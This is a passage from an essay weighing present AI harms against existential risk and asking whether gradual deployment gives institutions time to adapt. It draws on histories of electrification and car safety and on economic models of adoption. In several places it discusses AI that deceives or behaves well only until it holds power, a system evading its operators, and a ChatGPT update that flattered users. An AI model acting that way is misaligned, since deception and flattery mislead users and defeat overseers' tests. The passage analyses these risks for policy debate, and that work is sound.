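The March letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of very large language models. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, responded through DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded. They agreed with the letter about watermarking synthetic media, but criticized it for addressing none of the harm already under way. They pointed to immigrants facing automated border surveillance, workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering AI outputs, and artists whose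 work companies had taken for profit. They called for regulation that would make companies disclose their training data and the design of their models, and hold them responsible for what their products put out.

They also objected to the letter's talk of "adapting" to AI. They replied that the race to build larger systems is a series of decisions companies make for profit, and that the law can change those decisions. On this view, comparing warning time with adaptation time concedes too much, because it takes the technology's arrival for granted.

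In June *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the editors complained that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. The editors also complained that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

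The critics make three claims, and each could be true without the others. The first is that present harms are certain and have identifiable victims. The second is that dealing with these harms builds the institutions that society will need for later problems. The third is that talk of distant catastrophe draws attention and money away from present harms.

### Certain harms and known victims

In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender list wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation, deepfake pornography and routine discrimination in housing and criminal justice. Establishing that these harms occur requires no forecast. Mitchell made the moral argument in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have." A person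 arrested because of a face-recognition error has a claim on the government today, while the victims of a future loss of control are still hypothetical.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a reply to the May statement, adds that priorities should be urgent as well as important. It argues that if the industry leaders who signed really thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have been shutting down their data centres. This challenge is fair only to people who fear the next model rather than one ten years away.

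Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) is more conciliatory. It accepts that highly capable AI could threaten humanity and that protective measures will eventually be necessary. But it puts present harms first because resources are limited and, in July 2025, there seemed to be "still plenty of time". It reasoned that improvement had slowed and that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at the level of an ordinary technician. Both reasons are now out of date. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research. The present harms are as real as they were, but the case for letting existential risks wait is much weaker.

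### Whether talk of catastrophe is a distraction

According to BMJ's *Beyond the robot apocalypse* (2024), catastrophe "sells too well" and makes misinformation or a loss of privacy look trivial. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with its opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read five about AI's immediate dangers, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would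 not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risks, raising the capability rating by about a quarter point on a five-point scale. If the critics are right, the same headlines should have made people less worried about immediate harms.

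| Effect of existential headlines on ratings of immediate harms | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18, significant | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42, just short of significant | +0.11, not significant |

These significance results are corrected for the large number of tests that Hoes and Gilardi ran. Only the fall of 0.42 fits the critics' prediction, and its corrected p-value of 0.051 narrowly missed the usual threshold. But no such fall appeared in the repeat. Participants also consistently thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely.

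Reading five headlines in one sitting is limited exposure compared with years of news coverage. A bigger limitation is that participants can rate every danger as serious, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, therefore treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open the effect on institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

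Evidence on policymakers is thin. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) identified only one earlier survey of American policymakers' opinions on AI, so the evidence has to come mainly from what governments did. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, issued only months after the extinction statement, still covered bias, fraud and job displacement. Swoboda and colleagues point out that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023 fits the critics' account better, since three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential danger. By the Paris summit of 2025, however, governments had moved away from that subject, a shift Brookings welcomed.

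Funders also continued to support the critics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League and $1.1 million to DAIR. Each grant was larger than the one it gave the same group in 2021. Nobody knows what the groups would have received without the extinction statement.

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) sorted 6,442 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They found 2,959 purely on ethics, meaning mostly the fairness and accountability of existing systems, and 2,874 purely on safety, which includes technical reliability as well as existential risk. Ethics research might have grown faster without competition from safety, but the similar counts give little sign that researchers are neglecting it.

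Most AI researchers don't seem preoccupied with extinction either. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 of them, and only 3% named existential risk as their main worry. The survey was conducted in summer 2024, before reasoning models, as Tech Brew (2025) noted, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* puts its response rate at just 4%. People can also take a danger seriously without it being their main worry. In another survey, which Hoes and Gilardi cite, the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to an outcome such as extinction.

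*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of risk that most concerned them for the five years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 26.8%, followed by centralised power and disinformation. That list would be difficult to assign to either camp.

The critics may still be right about particular budgets or meetings, but little evidence supports the distraction argument as a general claim about the years since 2023.

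### Whether the same institutions serve both

Some writers who disagree about the long-term danger of AI agree that addressing its present harms would help reduce that danger. Blake Richards and colleagues, who doubt that superintelligence is a serious threat, argued in Noema in 2023 that work on present concerns would also reduce longer-term risks. A flawed and not very intelligent system could cause mass death if someone connected it to nuclear weapons. Brauner and Chan, who do worry about extinction, argued in TIME that fixing current problems could help prevent it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage from today's systems could make other existential risks worse.

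In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2024), law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin work out what this would mean for regulation. They give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. This can catch abusive output before customers see it, and also show how easily people can manipulate the model and how much dangerous information it contains. Government screening before release could catch both discriminatory and dangerous products. Liability for accidents with driverless cars encourages developers to test more carefully in general. Once a law exists, legislators can amend it to cover a new threat more easily than they can write a new one.

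If Tokson and colleagues are right, work on present harms shortens the time needed to adapt to later ones. An agency that already has inspectors and legal powers does not have to spend years acquiring them.

They also argue, less convincingly, that fear of catastrophe will win support for regulation from people who care little about discrimination or privacy. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that those about existential risk did the least to move people to act, while those about jobs and children did the most. This finding also counts against the BMJ's complaint that the existential risk message is too persuasive.

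Work on present harms overlaps only partly with work on distant risks. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from AI ethics and AI safety. Both fields work on auditing, misuse, unreliable benchmarks and ways to explain a model's decisions. But only the ethics papers dealt with people's lack of any way to challenge an automated decision, and only the safety papers dealt with monitoring a model's written reasoning. A right of appeal helps someone whom an algorithm has wrongly refused a benefit, while monitoring might catch a system that is evading its operators, and neither would help with the other problem. Swoboda and colleagues give another example in cleaning bias and abuse out of training data, which is a sensible response to present harms but may be useless against existential ones.

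Expertise does not move easily between the fields either. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified how each paper treated the other field, using a language model and checking part of its work by hand. They found that 95.4% did not engage with it in any depth and only 59 tried to join the two. None of those 59 dealt with making systems robust against attack, though a fifth of the disengaged papers did. So a regulator set up for present harms might face a later danger with staff and legal powers but no test for the behaviour it most needed to detect.

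Some critics don't want an alliance between people working on present harms and people worried about extinction. Bender has said that the two groups are "not natural allies." In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) suggest ordinary risk management, comparing society to a chemical company that has to prevent spills this year while changing its whole business for the future. They concede that this is unlikely to satisfy Bender.

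### Starting before the problem is present

The most serious objection to putting present harms first comes from *Managing AI Risks* (2023), which argues that society must prepare for the largest risks "well before they materialize". Society took decades to acknowledge and confront climate change, and decades could be too long for AI. If preparation takes years, a government that waits for the problem to appear will start too late.

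How soon society must start preparing for a distant danger depends on how far away the danger is and how long preparation takes. If the danger is twelve years away and preparation takes three, society can work only on present harms for the next nine years and still be ready in time. If preparation takes fifteen years, society is already three years late, however many people the danger would kill.

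This makes the reply different from the one based on severity in Price's *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. As a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from species-threatening AI, he suggests the rate of serious accidents in commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights. His argument is a good reason to take a small chance of extinction seriously, but it does not settle when to start work on preventing it. Someone who fully accepted the argument, and had twelve years to do three years' work, could reasonably spend the next nine on wrongful arrests, while someone who cared far more about wrongful arrests could still agree that a fifteen-year job has to begin now, perhaps on a small budget.

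Severity matters once the dates are uncertain, because a worse disaster justifies a larger margin for error. But much of the disagreement between Brookings and *Managing AI Risks* is about dates. Both accept that very capable AI would need safeguards, but Brookings would put them off because it expects a long warning. Gebru and her co-authors think the "powerful digital minds" of the March letter are imaginary, so they see no date by which safeguards against them must be ready.

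## The case that gradual deployment gives institutions time

Much of the disagreement over priorities is about when very capable AI will arrive. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, think that date matters less than most people assume. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), they argue that AI does good or harm mainly when people use it, and that people take decades to make full use of a powerful technology. If they are right, even a sudden advance in a laboratory would leave courts, regulators, firms and workers time to adapt.

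In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use "normal" to include technologies as major as electricity and the internet, and they expect AI to change most jobs. They argue that people can stay in control of AI without drastic policies or scientific breakthroughs, using methods that have worked on other dangerous technologies.

### Four stages between an invention and its effects

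Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of AI into four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Product development, which they call innovation, turns the method into something people can use. In adoption, a person or firm decides to use it. In diffusion, its use spreads more widely, and organisations, laws and habits change to fit. For example, a laboratory trains a better model, a software company builds a legal research tool on it, and some lawyers try the tool. Much later, law firms change how they train juniors and bill clients, and courts change what they expect a lawyer to check.

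In a talk also called *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan gave a way to measure each stage and listed the main things that slow it down.

| Stage | How to measure it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd into the same ideas |
| Product development | Studies of how much a product helps professionals | Capable systems are still unreliable; the last details of real work are hard |
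| Adoption | Surveys of users | People need time to learn; mistakes are dangerous |
| Diffusion | Economic indicators | Firms have to reorganise; laws and norms have to change |

They worry least about invention, though they see some limits on it. For example, AI researchers neglected neural networks for decades, and one design, the transformer, has dominated the field for most of the last ten years. But they say their argument would hold even if invention sped up without limit, because the later stages would still be slow.

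Product development is slower than benchmark scores suggest. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of people taking the American bar exam, but a lawyer's job is not answering exam questions. Preparing a court filing is harder to grade than sorting legal requests by subject, and automating it would change the profession far more. Organisations also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. In Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a debate with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, Narayanan said that AI could learn to handle unusual cases without hand-written code, but would often have to learn by doing real tasks inside organisations. The gap between capability and reliability has narrowed since 2025, most clearly in software, where AI agents now often finish work that would take a skilled person a day.

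Adoption depends on people changing their habits. In 2024 about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Diffusion takes longest because many people have to change together. For example, a lawyer can start using a research tool alone, but can't rewrite the rules of court alone.

These stages also feed back into each other. A product improves when its developers see how it fails in use, and the improved product then attracts more users. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, notes that this implies each round of AI progress has to wait until people have widely deployed the previous one. But it replies that an AI extremely good at programming may have acquired general skills that let it improve at other things with little feedback.

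### Where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the feedback loop to be slowest where errors do the most damage. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, took a few hours to learn to beat any human at chess by playing against itself. Losing did no harm, so it could play millions of games. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. This took more than two decades because developers had to show that a car worked on a few roads before they could put it on more.

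Narayanan and Kapoor give another example from hospitals. Epic, which makes medical records software, sold a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but when outside researchers checked it in 2021, it missed two thirds of the cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what the doctor already knew. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that such errors are hard to find in complex models, which is a reason for hospitals and regulators to move slowly.

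The sepsis tool also counts against them. Hundreds of American hospitals were using it before anyone independent had published a proper test. The hospitals had reason to be careful because errors could do serious harm, but they still had to know that there were errors. Automated share trading also spread quickly, although mistakes in it are expensive. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators responded in five weeks with rules that pause trading in a share whose price moves too far too fast. They could act that quickly because everyone had seen the crash, and markets had used trading pauses before.

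Companies may also have commercial reasons to be careful. Narayanan and Kapoor compare four developers of self-driving cars. Waymo, the most cautious, leads the market. Cruise lost its permits and closed, Uber sold its self-driving unit, which had been notorious for lax safety, and Tesla faces lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor think that differences in safety helped cause these outcomes, and that regulators did relatively little beyond setting standards, gathering evidence and keeping the power to revoke a licence.

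They admit that social media went differently. People can usually see which car hit someone, but researchers argue for years over whether a feed algorithm contributed to teenagers' growing unhappiness, and meanwhile competitors copy the algorithm. Some uses of AI will resemble transport and others will resemble social media, so the argument from damaging errors applies only to some of them. It works best where the damage is visible, happens soon, and affects someone who can do something about it.

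Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to catastrophic risks. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They reply that nobody would give such a system that much power before it had behaved well when making less important decisions. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible ran red lights or stole the paperclips, its owner would switch it off and the developer would redesign it.

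A system that behaved well only until it had power would pass the test of gradual deployment. Proponents of gradual deployment accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on before and during deployment. Advances in AI also help people detect deception, and defenders can inspect a model's internals. The argument depends on these measures being enough, because it assumes that a system's early behaviour is representative of its later behaviour.

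They expect some harms to come as a surprise, so they want governments to concentrate on resilience. That includes early warning systems, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and more technical expertise in government. These measures would be useful even if AI turned out to be more dangerous than they think.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor clarified later

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, partly to correct readers who had taken them for sceptics. OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many people the month before, and some of them had turned to the pair's earlier essay for an explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor did not want this support. They had predicted that AI's effects would come slowly, not that the technology would improve slowly, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough would be evidence for or against their view.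 When asked what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would be much like 2025.

They also distinguished deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new ability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people may not use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of users turned to them on a given day.

But Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that a new AI ability reaches everyone at once, and people have to keep deciding whether to use it. In the 1990s, by contrast, people who got the internet usually waited years for computers to become affordable, and in the meantime tried it at work or at a friend's house. The connection was slow and there was little to see, so they learned as the internet grew. Narayanan and Kapoor think the change speeds up diffusion only slightly, though diffusion feels much faster as a result.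 The change could matter more for warning time than they allow, because a fraudster can use a new ability even if 99% of users ignore it.

The guide also acknowledges that AI's social effects are hard to predict. Chatbots that seemed to feed users' delusions surprised most observers, while the manipulation of elections by AI, which many people had expected, had not materialised. If nobody can foresee the social effects, slow diffusion gives institutions time to react to them, but institutions still won't know which ones to prepare for.

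One of their examples is American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of not replacing it. An institution that takes decades to adopt a useful system may also take decades to adopt a defence. Slow diffusion can therefore lengthen both the warning time and the adaptation time that the test compares.

Narayanan and Kapoor write in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI learns to improve itself. In 2025 they thought AI was nowhere close to doing so, but AI's growing role in research has since weakened that judgement. They also argue that better design cannot remove obstacles outside the system, such as the need for a regulator's approval. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, sets out the contrary view that a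 sufficiently capable AI might fit itself to each organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that delay its own deployment. It traces this view to the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Such an AI would shorten the stages of deployment that depend on skill and effort more than those that depend on someone's permission.

Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed their work in Jotwell in June 2026, thinks their most valuable contribution is putting the burden of proof on people who say AI will be unlike every earlier technology. He also thinks they rely too much on resilience and should pay more attention to the few investors and companies that profit from AI. That is a serious problem for the argument that gradual deployment gives institutions time, because a powerful industry can use the extra years to prevent regulation.

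### Electrification

Thomas Edison's company was selling light bulbs by 1880, and New York and London had generating stations soon afterwards. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) reports that in 1899 electric lighting had reached only 3% of American homes, and that electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Both figures took about two more decades to reach 50%. The large gain in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s, some forty years after the first power stations.

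The delay had more to do with the layout of factories than with the motors. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine, and shafts and belts carried its power to every machine. According to History News Network, owners therefore stacked the work on several floors around the engine, and all the belts ran at the same speed. The first owners to electrify often just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. They saved some fuel but still had to run the whole system to use a single machine.

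The real gain came from giving each machine its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order the work required, on a single floor, in a better-lit building of lighter construction. They could also stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this layout required a new factory, and a company with a sound steam-powered building had no reason to demolish it. Owners also had to train workers differently and give them more control over the pace of the work, and nobody knew in advance which arrangements would succeed.

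David was writing about computers. In 1990 they had spread faster than the electric motor had at the same age, but only about 10% of the world's businesses used them. Steam was slow as well. An IMF article (2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that most of steam's productivity gains in Britain came only after 1830, some sixty years after James Watt patented his improved engine. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise productivity eventually, partly because it also speeds up research, but they note that such technologies have historically taken a long time to spread through the economy.

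Three technologies are a small sample, and AI differs from all of them in that a firm can get a new model through an internet connection it already has. To electrify, factory owners had to buy motors and put up buildings. Firms adopting AI still need to reorganise work, which was the slow part of electrification, but they can change software and job descriptions faster than they could rebuild a factory.

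A more basic difficulty is that David measured benefits, and harm can come much earlier. On 11 October 1889, a telegraph lineman named John Feeks died on live wires above a Manhattan street, and within months the city was cutting down unsafe cables. Insurers and engineers agreed on a national electrical code in 1897, when almost no American factories ran on electric motors. Electricity killed people, and society adapted to that danger, decades before it made industry noticeably more productive. The forty-year delay is therefore a better guide to how long AI may take to transform the economy than to how soon it will hurt someone.

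### Car safety

Narayanan and Kapoor write that transport safety standards have had over a century to develop, and that in the early decades people did not see safety as the carmaker's responsibility. The American record on car safety is the best evidence that institutions learn from a technology as it spreads, but it also shows that people can be harmed while they learn.

On 13 September 1899 an electric taxi struck Henry Bliss as he stepped off a streetcar in New York. He died the next day and is the first pedestrian known to have been killed by a car in the United States. Governments first regulated drivers and roads. Massachusetts and Missouri introduced driving licences in 1903, and Cleveland installed electric traffic signals in 1914. In 1916 New York's highest court allowed Donald MacPherson to sue Buick after a defective wooden wheel made his car collapse, even though he had bought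 the car from a dealer.

These measures partly worked. For every 100 million miles that Americans drove, about 24 people died in 1921 and 5.5 in 1966. Better roads, more experienced drivers and better emergency care all helped. But Americans were driving so much more that the total number of deaths kept rising. The National Safety Council calculated that the millionth victim died in December 1951, and about 51,000 people died in 1966 alone.

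Cars themselves changed less. In 1942 Hugh DeHaven, a researcher at Cornell, published a study of people who had survived falls from great heights. He showed that the body can withstand enormous force if it is spread out, which meant that a better-designed car interior could save people in a crash. Volvo introduced the modern three-point seat belt in 1959. American manufacturers generally held that drivers caused accidents and that buyers would not pay for safety.

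That changed after Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in November 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee. President Johnson signed a national car safety law in September 1966, and the main standards applied to cars built from January 1968.

Adaptation took about 25 years from DeHaven's study, or 68 from the death of Henry Bliss. Manufacturers had to comply 16 months after the law was signed, so implementation took very little of that time. Most of it was spent recognising that the car, and not just the driver, was the problem, and overcoming the industry's reluctance to accept this. Later measures were no quicker. Regulators first proposed automatic protection such as airbags in 1969, but front airbags became compulsory in all new cars only in the late 1990s. When New York became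 the first state to require people to wear seat belts, in 1984, about one American driver in seven wore one.

The eventual gains were large. The federal road safety agency estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technology had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960. By 2019 the death rate was about a fifth of its 1966 level.

An advocate of gradual deployment can fairly point out that no single crash threatened the country, and that the country could learn from each one. But the response still took most of a lifetime, even though everyone could see that tens of thousands of people were dying in crashes every year. Slow diffusion gives institutions a chance to adapt, but they may not take it for decades.

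### From GPT-2 to iterative deployment

AI developers make a similar argument for releasing their systems in steps and learning from each one. OpenAI first tried this with GPT-2, a language model it announced on 14 February 2019. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI worried that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so at first it published only a version about a twelfth of that size. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November.

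In those nine months OpenAI worked with outside researchers. A Cornell survey found that readers rated the full model's text only slightly more credible than the next largest version's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

Two recent graduates of Brown University built a copy of the full GPT-2 model for about $50,000 in computing and published it in August. A developer can stage a model's release only while its rivals cannot yet make the same thing. People probably also learned little about the danger from the staged release. GPT-2 wrote rambling text that few fraudsters would have wanted, so the absence of misuse was weak evidence about the risks of later models.

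OpenAI offered GPT-3 through a controlled service from 2020, and real use revealed kinds of abuse that no laboratory exercise had ranked as top concerns. *Lessons Learned on Language Model Safety and Misuse* (2022) reports that the company had prepared for disinformation campaigns, but that the actual abuse included spam for dubious medical products and racist role-play.

OpenAI came to call its approach iterative deployment. In *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023), its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening and to put regulation in place. He added that the company might change course if the dangers of releasing its systems outweighed the benefits. When OpenAI released GPT-2, it expected human-level AI to arrive in a single jump, so extreme caution with weak systems seemed like useful practice.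 By March 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, it had explicitly dropped that view. It now expected a continuous series of improving systems, and thought that learning from the current one was the way to make the next one safe.

This belief is convenient for a company that earns money from each release, though that does not make it false. The bigger problem is that "gradual" has changed meaning. GPT-2 was released in steps that limited what people could get. Under iterative deployment, each step is a new model that may reach hundreds of millions of people within days.

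On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update to everyone that flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company's tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update first had liked it, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after its release. Full-scale use had exposed a fault that the small trial missed, and OpenAI could reverse most of the change quickly.

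### The economics of waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models how fast a society should adopt a technology that might turn out to be dangerous. Each sector of the economy can keep an old, safe technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have a hidden danger. If it does, a disaster will eventually reveal it, and some of the sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Each year without a disaster makes society a little more confident that there is no danger.

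The model uses these quantities, with the values Acemoglu and Lensman chose for an example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| *O*, *N* | Quality of the old and the new technology | Equal at the start |
| *g*, *G* | Yearly growth of *O* and *N* | 2%; 2.6% or 3.8% |
| *ρ* | Discount rate, by which future output counts for less | 4% |
| *μ* | Current probability that the danger exists | 20% at the start |
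| *λ* | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if the danger exists | 5% |
| *η* | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| *α* | How well the new technology suits the sector | 1 |
| *δ* | Damage after a disaster, as a multiple of *N* | 1 to 5, depending on the sector |

A sector should switch only when

*αN* − *O* > *μλη* × [ *O* / (*ρ* − *g*) + (*δ* − *α*)*N* / (*ρ* − *G*) ].

The left side is the extra output from using the new technology now. On the right, *μλη* is the rate at which a disaster strikes and traps the sector. The brackets contain the loss from being trapped, which is all the future output of the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds what the new technology produces. Both are discounted to the present.

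At the start the old and new technologies are equally good, so switching brings no benefit and no sector should switch. Over time the new technology becomes better than the old one, and the probability that it is dangerous falls as years pass without a disaster, from 20% to about 8% after 20 years. The safest sectors switch first and the most dangerous last. Adoption starts slowly and then speeds up, and in the example it takes about 40 years to complete.

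Surprisingly, a technology that improves faster can warrant slower adoption. With growth of 3.8% instead of 2.6%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons. The damage grows with the technology's power, so being stuck with a fast-improving technology is worse. And when future output is growing almost as fast as society discounts it, society loses very little by waiting a few years.

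The model is more useful for explaining why to wait than for estimating how long, because these dates depend heavily on its inputs. In the fast case, growth of 3.8% is so close to the discount rate of 4% that the formula multiplies the yearly damage by 500. With a discount rate of 6%, the same condition would give full adoption after about 24 years for the faster technology and 31 for the slower one, so the surprising result would disappear. It also disappears in sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefit. The initial 20% is simply twice the median risk of existential catastrophe in a survey of AI experts.

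Acemoglu and Lensman argue that companies will switch to a new technology too early. Each company weighs the decision as society would, but counts only the part of the damage that it would suffer itself. Sectors can also switch in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation might be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, in which case the sector that society wants to switch last would be among the first. A tax could correct this if regulators knew the damage in each sector, but a single tax on all sectors would slow everyone down without changing the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest letting sectors with low potential damage use the technology freely, and keeping it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk looks small.

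This argument assumes that society learns just by waiting, because evidence of danger in the model arrives at the same rate whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this as a simplification, arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread, but they accept that early use might teach society something.

The economist Joshua Gans thinks their conclusion depends on this assumption. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), he distinguishes learning in the laboratory, which needs only time, from learning by doing, which needs people to use the technology. A laboratory can test whether a drug is toxic, but effects that depend on how people respond are harder to test there. Generative AI might make students lazier by doing their homework, or it might give them a good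 private tutor, and a short experiment would not show which effect is larger once schools have adapted.

If AI's harms can be discovered only through use, society learns nothing about them by waiting. In Gans's two-period model, wider use of AI in the first period makes any harm more likely to show. Gans compares how much AI society should adopt in that period with how much it should adopt if it could learn nothing.

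| | Society can withdraw AI | Society cannot withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| People learn only from use | Adopt more | Adopt less if optimistic, more if pessimistic |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Adopt less if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

An optimist here expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage on average. When society cannot withdraw AI, an optimist who would otherwise have adopted it everywhere should hold some back in case bad news comes. A pessimist who would have adopted none may want to try some, because good news would open up a benefit otherwise out of reach. But a pessimist so gloomy that no plausible news would help should adopt nothing.

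In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans calls for more small-scale experiments to find harms while society can still limit the damage. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles make a similar proposal in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Under their scheme, a regulator either lets a developer release a system at once or requires a restricted trial and uses the results to approve or withdraw the system. Both proposals depend on the tr
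ials finding the harms.

### What a small trial is worth

Consider a technology that yields 10 in each of two periods at full use. There is a 20% chance that it is harmful. If it is, full use causes a one-time loss of 100, after which society withdraws it. Adopting it fully at once brings 10 in the first period, an expected loss of 20, and an 80% chance of another 10 in the second:

10 − 20 + 8 = −2.

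On these terms society should leave the technology alone. Now suppose it begins with a trial at a tenth of full scale, and that the trial always reveals whether the technology is harmful. The gains and losses of the first period shrink to a tenth, while the second period keeps its full value:

1 − 2 + 8 = 7.

The trial has made full adoption worthwhile. But if the trial reveals nothing, the chance of harm is still 20%, and full use in the second period has an expected value of 10 − 20 = −10. Society should then stop, with an expected loss of 1 from the trial. If it instead takes the lack of bad news as proof of safety and goes ahead, its expected loss is 11 in total, much worse than with full adoption at the start.

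Most trials fall between these extremes. If a trial has a chance *r* of exposing the harm when the harm exists, and society goes ahead whenever it sees nothing wrong, the plan is worth 18*r* − 11, which is positive only if *r* is above about 61%. In this example, society would be better off without a trial that catches only half of all dangerous technologies.

The example illustrates Gans's point if the chance of finding the harm depends on the scale of use, so that a trial at a tenth of full scale finds it a tenth of the time. If the possible loss is also reduced from 100 to 80, full adoption at once is worth 10 − 16 + 8 = 2. A trial at half scale loses 3 on average in the first period and finds the harm only half the time, so the second period is worth just 1, for a total of −2. Full adoption does better than the trial because only full use is certain to reveal the harm. This holds only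 if society can survive the loss and withdraw the technology afterwards, since information about an irreparable loss would come too late to use.

Gradual deployment therefore helps only where small-scale use exposes the harm. Cars meet that condition, because a defective wheel can fail in a small fleet as well as a large one, and inspection can find the defect. OpenAI's update that made ChatGPT more flattering did not meet it, even though the harm was ordinary and the company was looking for problems. Social media may not have met it either, if its worst effects appear only when nearly everyone a teenager knows is using the same feed. An AI system that behaved well only while it had little power would fail the condition completely, because successful trials would increase people's trust in it without testing how it would behave with more power.

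## The case that some problems will arrive without usable warning

Some writers expect, for different reasons, that small trials will not catch several of AI's problems. People may see the evidence and disagree about what it means. A dangerous ability may appear abruptly, or inside a company that tells nobody. AI may speed up its own development until institutions cannot keep up, and criminals may use a new ability long before ordinary firms do. Other harms may grow so slowly that nobody has a reason to act in any single year.

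A warning is usable only if it leaves time to respond. If people argue about a ten-year warning for nine years, they have only one year left to act on it.

### No agreed signal

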